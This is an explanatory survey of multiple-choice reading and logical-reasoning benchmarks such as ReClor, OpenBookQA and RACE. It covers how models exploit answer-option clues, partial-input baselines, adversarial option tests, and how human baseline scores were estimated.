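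Epoch AI's *OpenBookQA* page has an outdated description of the task, which it says involves combining "the given fact" with everyday knowledge. Ai2 announced that it would archive its leaderboards in mid-May 2025 and take no new submissions, so newer scores come mostly from developers and researchers who run the questions themselves and choose their own format.

Without the book, OpenBookQA measures whether a model has learned elementary science and everyday facts in training and can apply them to a short question. That is reasonable to test, but it is closer to the memorisation that an open-book exam is meant to avoid. It also makes a wrong answer harder to interpret. If a model given the book misses the heat question, it has either overlooked the fact about metal or failed to connect it with steel, whereas a model without the book may not know the fact.

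The original test would now be easy to run, because the whole book is about 12,400 words and fits in a current model's prompt. BERT could read at most 512 words and word fragments at a time, enough for about 50 of the book's facts, so Banerjee and colleagues had to search for the right ones.

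## What did ReClor test, and how did models pass it?

ReClor gives the model the facts in a short passage, whereas OpenBookQA requires it to supply the missing ones. The question then asks what follows from those facts or what is wrong with an argument that uses them. Yu and colleagues wanted such a test because existing reading tests required almost no logical reasoning. They cite a count in which no MCTest questions and only 1.2% of SQuAD questions required it.

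Crowd workers would have struggled to write such questions, so the researchers collected 6,138 from open websites and books. About 91% come from real GMAT and LSAT papers and the rest from practice exams. Each question has its own passage, which averages 74 words compared with 322 in RACE, but the options are longer, at about 21 words each compared with 5. Many sentences in a RACE passage are irrelevant to a given question, but Yu and colleagues say that every sentence in a ReClor passage matters for its question.

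The exam questions have five options. To stay within fair use under copyright law, the researchers shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random. This raises the expected score from guessing from 20% to 25%, and it makes some questions easier than they were in the exam, because the deleted option is the most tempting wrong one a quarter of the time.

### Two questions worked through

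The first example in the ReClor paper is about car headlights. Where headlights are optional in good visibility, drivers who always have them on are less likely to have a collision than drivers who use them only in poor visibility. Yet laws that require headlights at all times do not reduce the total number of collisions. The question asks which of these statements, shortened here, best resolves the apparent conflict:

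- A. Where headlights are optional in good visibility, a quarter of drivers use them on clear days.
- B. Only very careful drivers turn on headlights that the law does not require.
- C. The places that require headlights at all times often have poor visibility by day.
- D. A law that requires headlights at all times is fairly easy to enforce.

The two facts conflict only if the headlights themselves prevented the collisions. Option B, the right answer, offers another cause. Careful drivers have fewer collisions with or without headlights, and requiring headlights doesn't make drivers more careful. Option A gives the size of one group of drivers but doesn't explain why that group is safer. Option C would explain why the law helped only a little, since drivers in foggy places would already have their lights on much of the time, but the records show that it didn't help at all. Option D makes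 the puzzle harder because it rules out the explanation that drivers ignored the law.

Another question requires finding the flaw in an argument about laws. The premise is that if laws are meant to make people happier, that aim gives us grounds for criticising them. The conclusion is that if laws have some other purpose, we have no basis for judging them, so existing laws are legitimate just because they are the laws.

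The argument starts from the premise that if the purpose of laws is happiness, we have a basis for criticising them. It then infers that if happiness is not their purpose, we have no such basis. This does not follow, because laws might exist to keep order, for example, and people could criticise them for failing to do so. The argument treats a *sufficient* condition, which is enough to make something true, as a *necessary* condition, without which it cannot be true. The right option describes this mistake without mentioning laws or happiness.

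The distractors describe other common reasoning errors, such as inferring a cause from a correlation, so a reader has to find the error in the passage to reject any of them.

### Seventeen types of question

Yu and colleagues sorted the 1,000 test questions by hand into 17 types. The four most common are finding a flaw (11.7%), finding a necessary assumption (11.4%), weakening an argument (11.3%) and strengthening one (9.4%).

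A *necessary assumption* is a claim that must be true for an argument to work. One passage describes slash-and-burn farming, in which farmers burn forest, grow crops on the fertile ash for three or four years, and move on when the soil is exhausted. The passage concludes that tropical forests will eventually disappear for good. This argument depends on the cleared forest not growing back well enough. A reader can check this by supposing that the forest does recover, in which case the conclusion no longer follows.

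A *weaken* question asks for a new fact that would undermine the argument. In one passage, supporters of DNA fingerprinting claim enormous odds against a chance match between a suspect and a sample from a crime scene. Their calculation assumes that the genetic characteristics in a pattern are independent of each other. The correct option states that the population contains subgroups whose members share certain sets of characteristics. To use invented numbers, if one person in ten has each of a pattern's three characteristics, one person in 1,000 has all three if the characteristics are independent, but one in ten does if the same people have all of them.

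*Match the structure* questions ask for another argument with the same form. One passage ridicules the idea that the government forbids any art it refuses to support by restating it as the claim that nobody may make art without a subsidy. This is the *contrapositive*, which turns "if not *A*, then not *B*" into "if *B*, then *A*" and has the same meaning. The right option does the same with drivers, restating "drivers who are not arrested have not broken the law" as "every driver who breaks the law gets arrested". One distractor's restatement reads "every driver who gets arrested has broken the law", which has a different meaning. The two options use nearly the same words, so counting shared words can't separate them.

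### The EASY and HARD sets

Exam writers can leave clues in their options too. In ReClor's training set, the right options are slightly longer on average than the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues did not try to filter such questions out, as SWAG's builders had done. They kept them in the test set and labelled the ones that models could answer from clues alone:

1. They took GPT, GPT-2, and the smaller versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa.
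2. They fine-tuned each model on ReClor's training questions, showing it only the four options.
3. They repeated this four times for each model with different *random seeds*, the numbers that control chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.
4. They labelled a test question EASY if at least one of the five models got it right in all four runs, and HARD otherwise.

The repetition was meant to rule out luck, since a model guessing at random would get only about four questions in 1,000 right four times in a row (0.25⁴). Each of the five models was consistently right on between 200 and 245 questions. The 440 questions that at least one model consistently got right became the EASY set, and the other 560 became the HARD set.

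The 0.39% figure would be right only if the four runs guessed independently, but they share a network design, pre-training and training questions, so they tend to prefer the same options, whether or not those preferences help. If all four learned to favour options that mention money, and this had nothing to do with the right answer, they would still be right on about a quarter of the questions, and on the same ones. Some EASY questions therefore probably contain no real clue. The models did find real clues in other questions, since they averaged 42% to 43% from the options alone.

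### Scores at release

The researchers then fine-tuned models on complete questions. In a further experiment, they fine-tuned the larger models on RACE before ReClor.

| Model | All | EASY | HARD | All, after RACE | HARD, after RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 30.8% | 40.2% | 23.4% | – | – |
| GPT | 45.4% | 73.0% | 23.8% | – | – |
| BERT-large | 49.8% | 72.0% | 32.3% | 54.5% | 39.3% |
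| XLNet-large | 56.0% | 75.7% | 40.5% | 62.4% | 50.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.6% | 75.5% | 40.0% | 65.1% | 54.3% |

Ten graduate students averaged 63.0% and, unlike the models, did no worse on the HARD questions. Yu and colleagues concluded that the models were good at exploiting clues but "far from capable of performing real logical reasoning".

Scores on HARD are low partly because of how the researchers picked the questions. They put a question in the HARD set when five models could not reliably answer it from the options alone, so a model that relies on similar clues will do badly there whatever else it can do. Two larger models that were not used in the selection, RoBERTa-large and BERT-large, scored below chance on HARD when given only the options, at 22.5% and 21.3%. Clues that help on EASY questions point to wrong options on many HARD ones, so a model that uses both clues and reasoning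 starts at a disadvantage there. Bowman and Dahl's objection to filtered tests also applies here, although ReClor's researchers kept the EASY questions and published both scores.

Adding the passage to the question and options raised RoBERTa-large's score on HARD from 25.2% to 40.0%, but raised its score on EASY by only 3.5 points. The model was therefore using the passage, though we can't tell from these scores whether it was following the argument or doing something simpler, such as rejecting options that didn't fit the topic.

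Training RoBERTa-large on RACE before ReClor raised its HARD score by another 14 points and its EASY score by 3. RACE's school exams contain little formal logic. Yu and colleagues found that XLNet's gains from RACE were large on question types such as identifying an argument's main point, which may resemble questions in RACE and need less logic than most.

That explanation is plausible, but it undermines their conclusion. If practice on school reading exams could recover 14 points, part of the original shortfall was not due to a lack of logic. ReClor has only 4,638 training questions, while RACE has about 19 times as many, and a network may need more than 4,638 just to learn to check an option against a passage. The researchers also describe the HARD scores as close to random guessing or slightly better, which is true of GPT and GPT-2 but not of RoBERTa-large. Even after the extra practice,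 the models of 2020 still got almost half of the HARD questions wrong.

### Building logic into the model

Several teams tried to make up the shortfall by adding explicit logic to a pre-trained model. The best known of these systems is LReasoner, from Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text*. They illustrate it with a passage stating that people without keyboarding skills can't use a computer, and that people who can't use a computer can't write essays with a word processor. The question asks what must also be true. LReasoner handles it in four steps:

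1. A parser picks out key phrases and assigns each a symbol, here *K* for having keyboarding skills, *C* for being able to use a computer and *W* for being able to write essays with a word processor. Words such as "not" and "if" mark negations and conditions. The result is not-*K* → not-*C* and not-*C* → not-*W*.
2. The system derives new statements by two rules. Taking contrapositives gives *C* → *K* and *W* → *C*. Chaining these gives *W* → *K*.
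3. For each option, the system picks derived statements about the same symbols, turns them back into English and adds them to the text. The right option here is that anyone who can write essays with a word processor has at least some keyboarding skills, which is *W* → *K*.
4. RoBERTa or ALBERT scores each option in the usual way, now with the extra sentence.

The researchers also altered copies of the training passages by deleting, reversing or negating one condition, and trained the model to tell which passage supported the right answer. With both methods, RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 62.4% overall and from 40.0% to 47.5% on HARD.

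Much of this gain did not depend on logic. The altered passages alone raised the score by 5.4 points, but deleting a random sentence from each passage instead still raised it by 3.3. The 62.4% may also overstate LReasoner's usual performance. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *MERIt*, trained LReasoner five times on RoBERTa and got an average of 58.3%. They treat the published figure as a best run.

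*DAGN* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2021) used connecting words to identify logical structure. The system splits the passage and option at punctuation and at words such as "because" and "while", links neighbouring pieces in a graph, and updates each piece's representation using those of its neighbours. It scored 58.3% overall and 44.5% on HARD. Removing the graph lowered its development-set score by 1.2 points, or six questions out of 500.

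MERIt added pre-training instead of new model parts. Jiao and colleagues looked for Wikipedia articles in which a chain of sentences connects two names. A sentence from the article that mentions both names served as the right option, and the researchers made wrong options by putting the same two names into unrelated sentences. Many of these wrong options were false, so a model could have rejected them from general knowledge. To prevent this, the researchers added examples in which they replaced names throughout, so that the right option was false too. Leaving out these examples lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 57.9%.

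They tried the method on four models of increasing strength. DeBERTa is a later relative of BERT, here in two sizes.

| Model | All, without MERIt | All, with MERIt | HARD, without MERIt | HARD, with MERIt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 55.6% | 59.6% | 40.0% | 45.2% |
| ALBERT | 66.5% | 70.1% | 58.4% | 61.0% |
| DeBERTa, smaller | 71.0% | 73.1% | 60.9% | 64.4% |
| DeBERTa, larger | 75.3% | 78.1% | 68.4% | 72.9% |

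MERIt added between 2 and 4 points to the overall score each time. Replacing RoBERTa-large with the larger DeBERTa added almost 20 points overall and 28 on HARD, with no special treatment of logic. The LReasoner results follow the same pattern. Its added logic raised RoBERTa's score by at most 6.8 points, while plain ALBERT scored 10.9 points higher than plain RoBERTa.

Microsoft announced that LReasoner, developed by its Asian research laboratory, led ReClor's public leaderboard with 76.1% and had significantly exceeded human performance. On the HARD questions, it scored 0.3 points higher than the graduate students. The entry was presumably an ensemble, since the best single LReasoner model had scored 70.7%. Researchers continued for years to add logic to language models, mostly older ones. *PathReasoner* (2024) reported 64.1%, higher than every other graph-based method it compared but lower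 than ALBERT alone had scored three years earlier.

### The hardest types

Explicit logic could help with only some of the questions. The types that depend most directly on chains of "if" statements, such as implication and sufficient assumption, each make up less than 5% of the test set. Rules of inference can't produce the answer to the DNA question, for example, because the fact about subgroups does not follow from the passage.

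Wang, Zhong and colleagues broke down their ALBERT results by question type. Plain ALBERT did worst on implication questions (43.8%), and LReasoner raised that to 54.3%. It also raised match-the-structure from 56.7% to 86.7%, although that is only nine more right answers out of 30. LReasoner did worse than plain ALBERT on weaken questions (59.3% compared with 64.6%) and the same on match-the-flaw questions (61.3%). The researchers accept that their method suits neither type. *From LSAT* (2021) reports the same weakness on a set of LSAT questions, where LReasoner scored nearly 60% on these two types and above 70% on the others.

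Many of these types have only 30 to 50 test questions, so their scores could be off by about 15 points. The order of difficulty also changed with the model and the task. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023), which asked models why options were right or wrong, found no significant differences between types, and weaken questions were among those with higher accuracy.

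### Models without fine-tuning

In 2023 researchers began to test chatbots that had not been fine-tuned on ReClor. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023) tested them with one solved example in the prompt. ChatGPT scored 57.4%, slightly more than a small RoBERTa fine-tuned on ReClor (55.0%). GPT-4 scored 87.2%, about 9 points above the best MERIt model's test score and about 24 points above the graduate students' score.

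These scores come from the 500 development questions, because Yu and colleagues never published the test answers and instead score submissions through their leaderboard. The development set has no EASY and HARD labels, so the 87.2% doesn't show how much clues in the options helped.

Contamination is another concern. The answers to the test set are hidden, but the questions came from websites and books that may have been in a model's pre-training data. Liu, Ning and colleagues also tested how well models handled unfamiliar questions, using LogiQA, a similar dataset drawn from China's civil service exams. GPT-4 scored 72.3% on the original test set but only 58.5% on questions from 2022 and later, which might mean that the older questions were in its training data. However, the much smaller RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on LogiQA, fell by even more, from 48.8% to 33.2%, and it is unlikely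 to have memorised the older test questions. The newer questions may instead be harder or different in style.

Researchers still reported HARD scores in 2024, and by then they could show what the split had measured. In *Thought-Path Contrastive Learning via Premise-Oriented Data Augmentation for Logical Reading Comprehension*, Wang, Jian and Yang (2024) compared fine-tuned models with models that received three solved examples and wrote out their reasoning. One fine-tuned model was Mistral-7B, an open-weight model they had trained on explanations of why each option was right or wrong.

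| Model | Preparation | All | EASY | HARD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Fine-tuned | 55.6% | 75.5% | 40.0% | 35.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned with explanations | 71.2% | 78.8% | 65.2% | 13.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Three solved examples | 58.2% | 61.8% | 55.4% | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | Three solved examples | 89.3% | 90.5% | 88.4% | 2.1 |

GPT-3.5 and RoBERTa-large have similar overall scores, but GPT-3.5 scored 15 points higher on HARD and 14 points lower on EASY. GPT-3.5 saw only three solved examples, so it had little chance to learn how the wording of ReClor's right options differs from that of its wrong ones, whereas RoBERTa-large had trained on 4,638 questions. The EASY questions are therefore easy mainly for models that have learned those clues. GPT-4o's gap between EASY and HARD is small enough to be chance, which also suggests that the HARD questions need no more logic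 than the others. A good part of RoBERTa-large's shortfall on HARD, where it scored 40.0%, came from the clues it had learned, although in 2020 the score had looked like a sign of weak logic.

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and an early one, the open-weight QwQ-32B, passed GPT-4's score on ReClor. An updated version of *GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reports that QwQ-32B scored 93.8% on the development questions with no solved examples in the prompt. GPT-4 scored 87.2%, about 33 fewer right answers. QwQ-32B also scored 92.4% on the AR-LSAT puzzles, on which GPT-4 had got only a third right.

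## Could models answer without reading the passage?

Models scored well above chance on SWAG, OpenBookQA and ReClor when given only the answer options. Results like these matter most for RACE, because its questions are meant to test how well someone has read a passage.

### Training BERT on damaged exams

In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large on several altered versions of the RACE training data. They removed the passage, the question or both, or shuffled the words. A person would learn almost nothing from this material about how to answer the questions.

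| Training questions | RACE-M | RACE-H |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75.6% | 64.7% |
| Question's words shuffled | 72.7% | 62.5% |
| Passage's words shuffled | 63.2% | 56.6% |
| Question removed | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Passage removed | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| Passage and question removed | 41.9% | 45.3% |

BERT trained without the passages still scored about twice the chance level. It kept a little under half of the lead over guessing that it had with the passages on middle-school questions, and two thirds on high-school ones. Option length explains little of this, since always choosing the longest option scores only 29%. High-school answers average six words, compared with four for middle-school answers, which may leave more room for clues. The passages added 13 points on RACE-H, but this is probably an underestimate, because another team trained BERT-large to 70.1% on that test set.

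Si and colleagues damaged only the training questions and left the test questions intact, whereas an ordinary partial-input baseline removes the same part from both. This difference matters most for the shuffled passages. The researchers concluded that BERT does not need correct word order to solve the task, but the test passages were in normal English, and BERT had learned English word order in pre-training. The result does show that BERT could learn most of what it needed for RACE from which words appeared in the passage and the options.

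### Scrambled text and magnet options

Si and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on intact questions and then altered the test. In one attack, they shuffled the words of the question and the wrong options together and added the result to the end of the passage. In their example from MCScript, another reading test, the narrator wakes at seven and the wrong option is "9:00 am". The added text is "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?" If shuffling left a wrong option unbroken, they shuffled again so that the added text could not make a wrong answer true.

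Adding words from the passage to every wrong option lowered BERT's accuracy from 75.6% to 41.0% on RACE-M and from 64.7% to 34.5% on RACE-H. BERT was probably relying heavily on word overlap between the options and the passage.

In another attack, the researchers replaced all three wrong options with scrambled sentences from the passage. One RACE-H question asks why Jenny stays at home. The correct answer is that she doesn't have a job, and one of the scrambled options reads "'s work . is very He after a tired often day". A person only has to choose the only grammatical option. BERT scored 48.3% on RACE-M and 43.3% on RACE-H.

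These attacks show that BERT's method was fragile, but they are weaker evidence of how it answered ordinary questions. Even the wrong options in RACE are reasonable English, so fine-tuning never taught BERT to reject gibberish. A model that uses word overlap along with other information can also fail when an attack makes the overlap misleading.

Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias*, found a weakness that came from fine-tuning on RACE. They collected 8,372 options from RACE and measured how often a model preferred each one to all four options of an unrelated question. The model chose some of these "magnet options" about 80% of the time. The strongest were options like "all of the above", but ordinary sentences such as "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" also worked.

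The researchers then put a magnet option in place of one wrong option in each test question:

| Model | Original questions | With "A, B and C" | With the movie sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 68.1% | 16.7% | 52.4% |
| ALBERT-large | 75.2% | 6.4% | 50.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6% | 29.7% | 79.8% |

Twenty people answered a small set of such questions online. The magnets did not lower their scores, which were 90% on ordinary questions and 94% on altered ones.

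The "A, B and C" result occurs because these models score each option separately, so the input doesn't include the options the letters refer to. The models can learn at most how often an option with that wording is right, and teachers probably write "all of the above" mostly when it is correct. The movie sentence is more worrying, because a model could have rejected it by checking it against the passage. Still, Lin and colleagues easily reduced the fault by adding a magnet as a fifth option to every training question. The smaller BERT's score against "A, B and C" rose from 9.4% to 57.6%, and its score on ordinary questions fell by only about a point.

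### World knowledge

A model can also do well without the passage because it already knows the answer, or knows enough to rule out some options. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) includes a RACE question about the name of Mina's sister, with the options Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. The passage gives the answer as Emma. Nobody could know that without reading it, but David is an unlikely name for a sister.

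Liusie and colleagues measured how far such knowledge narrows the choice. They fine-tuned ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, on questions and options without passages, and tested it in the same way. The model gives each option *i* a probability *p*ᵢ. The uncertainty of the whole set is its *entropy*, measured in bits:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The *effective number of options* is then 2 to the power *H*. If all four options have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits and the effective number is 4. If one option has all the probability, the entropy is 0 and the effective number is 1. Here is the sister question with invented probabilities:

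| Option | Probability | −log₂ *p* | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sue | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Jenny | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| David | 0% | – | 0 |

The entropy is 1.5 bits, and 2 to the power 1.5 is about 2.8, so the model is nearly as uncertain as if it had three equally likely options. It gives David no probability and Emma a little more than the other two. A model that has read the passage should be almost certain of Emma, with an entropy near 0. The drop of about 1.5 bits, which the researchers call *mutual information*, measures how much the passage contributes.

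ELECTRA was tested on RACE++ (RACE with college exams added), CosmosQA (a reading test that depends on common sense) and ReClor. Each score combines the predictions of three copies of the model.

| What ELECTRA received | RACE++ | CosmosQA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 41.8% | 57.4% | 49.0% |
| Question and options | 57.3% | 68.5% | 51.8% |
| Passage and options | 68.2% | 79.0% | 68.4% |
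| Everything | 85.0% | 84.5% | 69.8% |

The model scored above 50% on all three tests without the passage. The paper introducing STARC, another reading test, reported a lower figure of 47% for RACE. ReClor's last two rows are odd because adding the question raised the score by only 1.4 points, or 7 more correct answers out of 500, yet a reader who doesn't know whether to strengthen or weaken an argument should often be unable to choose an answer. ELECTRA apparently got most of its score by judging which option fit the passage best.

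Liusie and colleagues took models trained on RACE++ and tested them on CosmosQA to separate general knowledge from clues peculiar to one test. The model trained on options alone scored 21.4%, which is below chance. The model trained on questions and options, without passages, scored 54.0%. So any clues that teachers left in the wording of RACE's options did not help on CosmosQA, but learning which answers suit a question did. On ReClor both models scored about 34%, so seeing the questions did not help there.

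The researchers also had three graduate students answer questions without the passages. The students got 92% right on the 100 questions where the model was most certain, and 32% on the 100 where it was least certain. Some of the easy questions barely depend on a passage, such as one asking what Google is mainly used for and another asking what "seasick" means. The passage raised the students' accuracy by about 70 points on 50 questions with high mutual information, and by less than 25 points on 50 questions with low mutual information.

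These questions test reading poorly, but a model that answers them from knowledge is doing what any well-informed candidate could do, not exploiting a quirk of the dataset. Liusie and colleagues therefore suggest that exam writers could use the measure to find questions that need better distractors.

### A professional exam board's questions

RACE's questions came from free websites. In *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could answer professionally written questions without the passage. They used 448 questions from Cambridge's English exams for non-native speakers, which Cambridge tries out on native speakers and selected students before use. The questions range from B1, for intermediate learners, to C2, the most advanced level. The researchers fine-tuned ELECTRA on RACE++, once with passages and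 once without, and ran both versions on the Cambridge questions.

| Test | Questions | With passage | Without passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 5,642 | 86.8% | 59.4% |
| Cambridge B1 | 115 | 90.4% | 50.4% |
| Cambridge B2 | 222 | 73.4% | 48.6% |
| Cambridge C1 | 72 | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| Cambridge C2 | 39 | 64.1% | 48.7% |

The Cambridge questions were harder than RACE's to answer without the passage, but a model still got half of them right. The comparison favours Cambridge, since the model had learned to recognise right answers from RACE's exams and may have missed clues typical of Cambridge's.

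Scores without the passage hardly changed from level to level. The researchers took this as evidence that the advanced exams are harder because they demand better comprehension, which seems reasonable. It also means that reading the passage helped the model little at the C1 level, where it added only four right answers out of 72.

### People without passages

Researchers had already found the same weakness in exams for people. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college students reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard for candidates who had the passage tended to be hard without it too. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading section largely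 measures something other than reading comprehension.

Freedle and Kostin disputed this in 1994. They related the difficulty of reading questions to 46 features of the passages and 19 of the questions. The passage features sometimes explained more than half of the differences in difficulty, while the question features explained little. In their reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, Katz and colleagues stressed that performance with the passages correlated highly with performance without them.

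That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because students who know many words and reason well will tend to do better on both versions, even if they read every passage carefully when they have it. Freedle and Kostin's result does not refute the original finding either, because a passage can make a question harder for students who read it even if other students guess the answer without it.

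In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions like those planned for the revised SAT, without the passages, and then asked what strategies they had used. The most common strategies, which were also the most successful, were to choose answers that agreed with the other questions in the set and to infer the missing passage's theme from all the questions and options together. BERT could not have used these strategies on RACE because it received one question at a time.

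Education Week (1994) reported that the 350 high-school juniors who took part did worse than 10,000 students who had read the passages, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions. Powers and Wilson had chosen able students, so the passages probably helped more than this comparison suggests. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* again found scores far above chance on the revised test, and judged more than 60% of the questions flawed.

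### What a partial-input baseline proves

If a model scores 50% without the passage, the questions contain clues to the answers. This does not show that a model trained with the passage ignores it, because the two models are trained on different inputs.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, using SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which crowd workers left so many clues. Their RoBERTa model scored 70% when given only the second sentence and 91% when given both. They then took items that a model had got right from clues and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. In one item, the second sentence says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original first sentence she is in a lush green field, so the second sentence contradicts it. In the new first sentence the ox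 is carrying her through the Sahara, so the second sentence must be true.

A model that relied on the second sentence would keep giving the old answer. RoBERTa switched to the correct new answer on 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI items. A word-counting classifier that also saw both sentences got 16%, so the rewriting had not simply added new giveaway words. RoBERTa was right on 90% of items that changed from contradiction to entailment but on only 42% of those that changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but cannot prove that it is.

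The opposite mistake is to trust a dataset because a partial-input baseline does badly on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed this by planting code words in SNLI. For example, if the first sentence contains A, then B in the second means entailment, D means neutral and F means contradiction. Other code words in the first sentence change these meanings, so neither sentence alone gives away the answer. A model that sees both can get every item right without understanding either sentence.

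Feng and colleagues also found a real case in SNLI, where BERT scored 70.1% from the second sentence alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the first sentence. Given the noun "camera" and the sentence "The young boy is crying", it correctly chose contradiction, apparently because children in SNLI's photo captions tend to smile at cameras. The added noun let BERT solve 15% of the items it had otherwise missed.

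A better test of whether a model uses the passage is to change the passage and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) did this automatically by swapping in text from another item. On reading tests that allow "no answer" as a response, a model that uses the passage should switch to "no answer" after the swap. The study found that reliance on clues varied with the task and the dataset, a less reassuring result than Srikanth and Rudinger's. Adding more solved examples to GPT-3's prompt made it more accurate but less sensitive to the swapped text. RACE has no "no answer" option, so this method cannot be applied to it directly.

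### Newer models

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) ran 21 open-weight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on RACE, without fine-tuning them, and varied the order of the prompt. These models process text from left to right, so their representation of each word can draw only on earlier words. If the passage comes last, a model processes the options before it has seen the passage.

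| Prompt | RACE-M | RACE-H |
|---|---|---|
| Passage first | 74.3% | 69.5% |
| Passage first, but with the options cut off from it | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Passage last | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| Passage last, then the options again | 63.6% | 59.7% |

For the second row, the researchers blocked attention from the words in the options to the passage. The drop of more than 30 points is direct evidence that these models use the passage when they can.

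When the passage came last, average accuracy over RACE and two other tests was almost the same as with no passage. The scores of about 49% on RACE are close to BERT's after training without passages. These newer models had not learned RACE's patterns from fine-tuning, so they must have relied on general knowledge, clues common to many exams, or RACE questions seen in pre-training.

Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger Google model, also did better with the passage first, averaging 87.4% against 75.5% over the same tests. When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, the gap shrank from 11.8 points to 2.0. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so the model can compare the options with the passage as it writes.

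In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 recent models on three sets of knowledge questions, which have no passages, both with the full question and with only the answer options. With the options alone, all the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting a model reason first raised its accuracy significantly in 25 of 36 comparisons with the full question, but in only 15 of 36 with the options alone.

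The researchers read 180 pieces of written reasoning on ARC questions from three of the models. In some, the model relied on crude clues, for example picking 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% if it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues argue that such success is not always a flaw, because working out the question takes knowledge and reasoning. They could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, although no guess matched an original word for word. Written reasoning may also differ from how a model actually reached its answer.

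One ARC question asks which would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the engine, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

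## How well did people do, and were the answer keys right?

Researchers who reported that a model had matched or passed people compared its score with one published human score: 73.3% or 94.5% on RACE, 88% on SWAG, about 92% on OpenBookQA or 63% on ReClor. Each human score comes from a different procedure, and the differences are large enough to change whether a model counts as having matched people.

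Lai and colleagues gave two figures for human performance on RACE. Mechanical Turk workers answered 73.3% of the 500 sampled questions correctly while sorting them into types. The researchers doubted that every worker had read the long high-school passages carefully, so they also checked questions themselves and found that 94.5% were unambiguous and had a correct answer. They called this share the ceiling of human performance, though it was not a score anyone achieved.

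For SWAG, five workers and the first author answered 100 questions. A single worker averaged 82.8%, the author (listed as an expert) got 85.0%, and the workers' majority vote got 88%. If the workers had made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be expected to be right on 96% of questions. They must often have made the same mistakes, which happens when a question is misleading or its key is debatable. The majority vote beat the expert, and Zellers and colleagues took this as a sign that the true upper limit was above 88%. It could also mean that SWAG contains questions on which sensible people disagree with the key.

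For ReClor, Yu and colleagues randomly chose 100 test questions, split them into ten tests of ten, and gave each test to a different graduate student. The students averaged 63.0%. Only one person answered each question, so the researchers could not take a vote or tell whether a wrong answer came from a hard question or a weak student. They also say that people need extensive training to get used to this kind of reasoning, so the average is a fair guide to how graduate students do on such questions but a poor guide to how well a practised candidate can do.

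### The OpenBookQA estimate

Mihaylov and colleagues used the most elaborate method to calculate OpenBookQA's human score. They reused the answers of the five workers who had checked each question, and a question stayed in the dataset only if at least four of them had answered it correctly.

They supposed that each question has some unknown probability that a randomly chosen worker gets it right, and they wanted the average of these probabilities. To limit the error, they applied *Hoeffding's inequality*. If someone averages *n* independent right-or-wrong answers, the chance that the result exceeds the true average by more than *t* is at most

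exp(−2*nt*²).

The test set has 500 questions with five workers' answers to each, so *n* is 2,500. With *t* = 0.03, the bound is exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%. The workers' answers were right 94.7% of the time, so the researchers subtracted three percentage points and reported 91.7%, with almost 99% confidence that true accuracy was at least that high. The same calculation gave 89.3% on the development set.

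The inequality requires a fair sample of answers, but these answers had been used to decide which questions to keep. Mihaylov and colleagues recognized this problem and argued that if the questions had been hard, they would probably not all have passed the check. But not all of them passed, since the workers' answers eliminated 2,183 of the 8,140 questions written.

The size of the bias can be worked out. Suppose workers get a question right with probability *p*. The chance that exactly four of five are right is 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*), and the chance that all five are right is *p*⁵. Among questions that pass, the expected share of right answers is therefore

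(4 − 3*p*) / (5 − 4*p*).

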